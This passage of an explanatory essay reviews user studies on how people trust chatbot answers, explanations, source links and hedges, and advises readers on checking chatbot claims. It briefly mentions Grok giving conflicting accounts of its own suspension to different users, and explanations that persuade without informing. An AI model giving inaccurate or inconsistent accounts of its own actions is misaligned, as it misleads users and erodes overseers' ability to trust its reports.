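Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 Americans. Each saw 40 academic or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants could not see. They calculated that confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

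They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result 50% of the time. The models' internal confidence ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% or 60% of the time. The explanations gave readers little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

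A second group of participants saw longer and shorter explanations of the same kinds of answer. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

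Deferring to the model was reasonable, though. In the multiple-choice tests, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on its answers, as do most people who ask why a platform banned them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. In the study, 308 American participants used an invented chatbot called Theta to help them answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. To write the explanations, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked why it was correct. For every question, ChatGPT gave a justification for both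 the right answer and the wrong one.

| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the changes in agreement matter more than its overall level. An explanation increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

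The last row is the most realistic, since chatbots that provide links usually give explanations too. Adding sources to wrong answers that had explanations reduced agreement by about six points, less than half the reduction when there was no explanation. Explanations also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question, with 65.3% doing so after Theta gave a wrong answer alone and 27.6% after it gave a wrong answer with an explanation.

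Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened the links, and 45 opened them every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also better than many that real chatbots provide, because Kim and colleagues had confirmed that they were real and relevant.

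Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement was 69.7% for these three and 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison is rough because the contradictions were accidental and tied to particular questions. False explanations can also be consistent. Grok gave conflicting accounts of its suspension, but mostly in replies to different users, so someone who read only one reply would not have seen the conflict.

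In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested explanations on harder problems. Participants who had finished high school judged a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from Indian engineering entrance exams. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves.

| What participants saw | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
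|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning notes | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations written afterwards persuade people without informing them. Their data support the claim that these explanations persuade better than the claim that they don't inform. Each group had 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements and could be off by ten points either way. The four-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group without any explanation, at 47.3%, against 43.9% in the group with explanations. Arguments for and against look promising but need a larger test.

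The researchers also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants agreed in 83.0% of cases when they had read an explanation written afterwards, and in 56.5% when they had read the model's actual notes. Yet the after-the-fact explanations came from a different model that had played no part in producing the answers. This preference helps explain why newspapers found the self-explanations of Grok and Replit's agent so quotable.

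### Whether hedges help

A chatbot that lacks evidence can at least say so, and readers do respond. *I'm Not Sure, But…* tested this in 2024 with 404 participants and eight yes-or-no medical questions. They could use any resource they liked, and most of them also had answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written, half of which were wrong. *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) compares three ways of presenting those answers with having no AI at all:

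| Condition | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's unclear, but..." on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference. It may have worked better because "I'm not sure" is about the speaker, while "It's unclear" can mean that the subject is uncertain for everyone. People who had no AI did best, and 92.9% of them reported searching the internet themselves, compared with only 19.1% of people who had AI answers without hedges.

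The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Hedging helped because it made people rely less on a system that was wrong half the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could make people less accurate by leading them to reject correct answers from the chatbot.

Explanations would be better if their wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where a participant happened to see "not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" with a medium-confidence one, or "sure" with a high-confidence one. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with ordinary explanations. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't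 provide a better one. The method also requires the model to be more confident in answers that are more likely to be correct.

Showing uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing several ways to display uncertainty. Marking it token by token made people agree with the AI more. Marking it for the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, but didn't make them agree more often. The researchers suspect that people relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

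### Credulous in places

People sometimes question a chatbot's claims in ordinary conversations, although these experiments might suggest that they believe whatever it explains at length. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users typed immediately after a chatbot's answer in two large collections of conversations. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users asked for support for the answer, asked whether it was right, or disputed it.

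The other 71.3% may not have believed what they read. They may have checked elsewhere or given up, and the transcript would show neither. The people in the data had also chosen to share their conversations, so they may not be typical. A language model did the sorting, though a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels.

Biswas and Lin also found that chatbots appealed to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but included a web address in only 1.33%. The exported conversations may have lost some links that users saw at the time. Still, a user who reads that "experts agree" and gets no link can only ask the same chatbot again, as the people who doubted Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas did.

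People can also be too sceptical. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first been warned in a short message that it was biased against their party, even though the message contained no information about whether ChatGPT was right on that policy.

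An earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found a similar problem when people used ChatGPT's fact checks of news headlines. DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that people who chose to view a check of a false headline may have ignored it even when it was accurate. The study used a limited set of headlines and a version of ChatGPT that is now old.

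Mei and colleagues found that users on X debated Grok in 13.5% of exchanges and criticised it in 7.9%. Some critics called Grok a mouthpiece for Musk, while others thought the mainstream media had captured it. Grok rarely gave in to users who were wrong and often wrote that it stood by the facts, unlike in its conversation with Cathy Vogan. This firmness is useful against false rumours, but Grok was equally firm with Caron when he had evidence that Grok lacked.

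Many users challenge chatbots' answers, and whole groups discount a chatbot because of its owner or its supposed politics, so it is too broad to call users simply credulous. But their doubt seems to depend more on whether they like the answer or trust the brand than on whether the chatbot could have known. The people who accused Caron had good reason to ask how Grok could recognise a photograph from the previous day, but few of them wanted to.

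### What a user can check

The most useful check is whether the answer leads to a source that had access to the facts. For Mariam's photograph, that source was the agency that employed the photographer. For a ban, it is the platform's notice or its reply to an appeal. A news article that quotes a chatbot only leads back to the chatbot. A user should open the link and look for the sentence that gives the cause, since a genuine page may not contain it.

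If the chatbot gives no link, the user can ask it to quote the passage in the conversation or search results that states the cause. This is better than asking "Are you sure?" because the user can check that the quotation is there. If the chatbot can produce only general rules or the user's own words, the explanation is a guess.

Users can also check an explanation by asking again in a new conversation, with memory and access to past chats switched off. The question should leave out the first answer and the user's own theory. "What is known about why X suspended this account?" works better than "Did X suspend me because of my copied messages?" If the second conversation produces a different cause, at least one answer is wrong, and the user has reason not to quote either.

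A user learns much less when a chatbot gives the same cause again than when it gives a different one, though people tend to feel otherwise. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. The participants then went through the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

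Whether agreement means anything depends on why the answers agree. Suppose two chatbots are each right 70% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that a mistaken chatbot is equally likely to pick any of ten wrong answers. They are both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. They both give the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

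0.49 / (0.49 + 0.009) = 98%

Suppose instead that both learned from the same material and always make the same mistakes. They agree every time but are still right only 70% of the time, so the second answer adds no evidence.

Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes, and a user can't tell where. AFP, Orsini and Mahieddine's agency, also showed Mariam's photograph to Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP articles. Like Grok, Le Chat placed her in Yemen. A user who checked Grok's answer with Le Chat would have concluded that two independent systems, made by different companies, had identified the picture. Most likely, both had learned from widely published photographs of the famine in Yemen.

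Asking one chatbot many times has the same weakness. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* introduces a public tracker that shows the median of Grok's replies about each post it is often asked about. The median reduces the effect of random variation between replies, but it still contains any error that most of them share. Indicator suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single verdict on breaking news or pictures of a conflict. With one reverse image search, DW found out who had photographed the girl begging for food and on which day.
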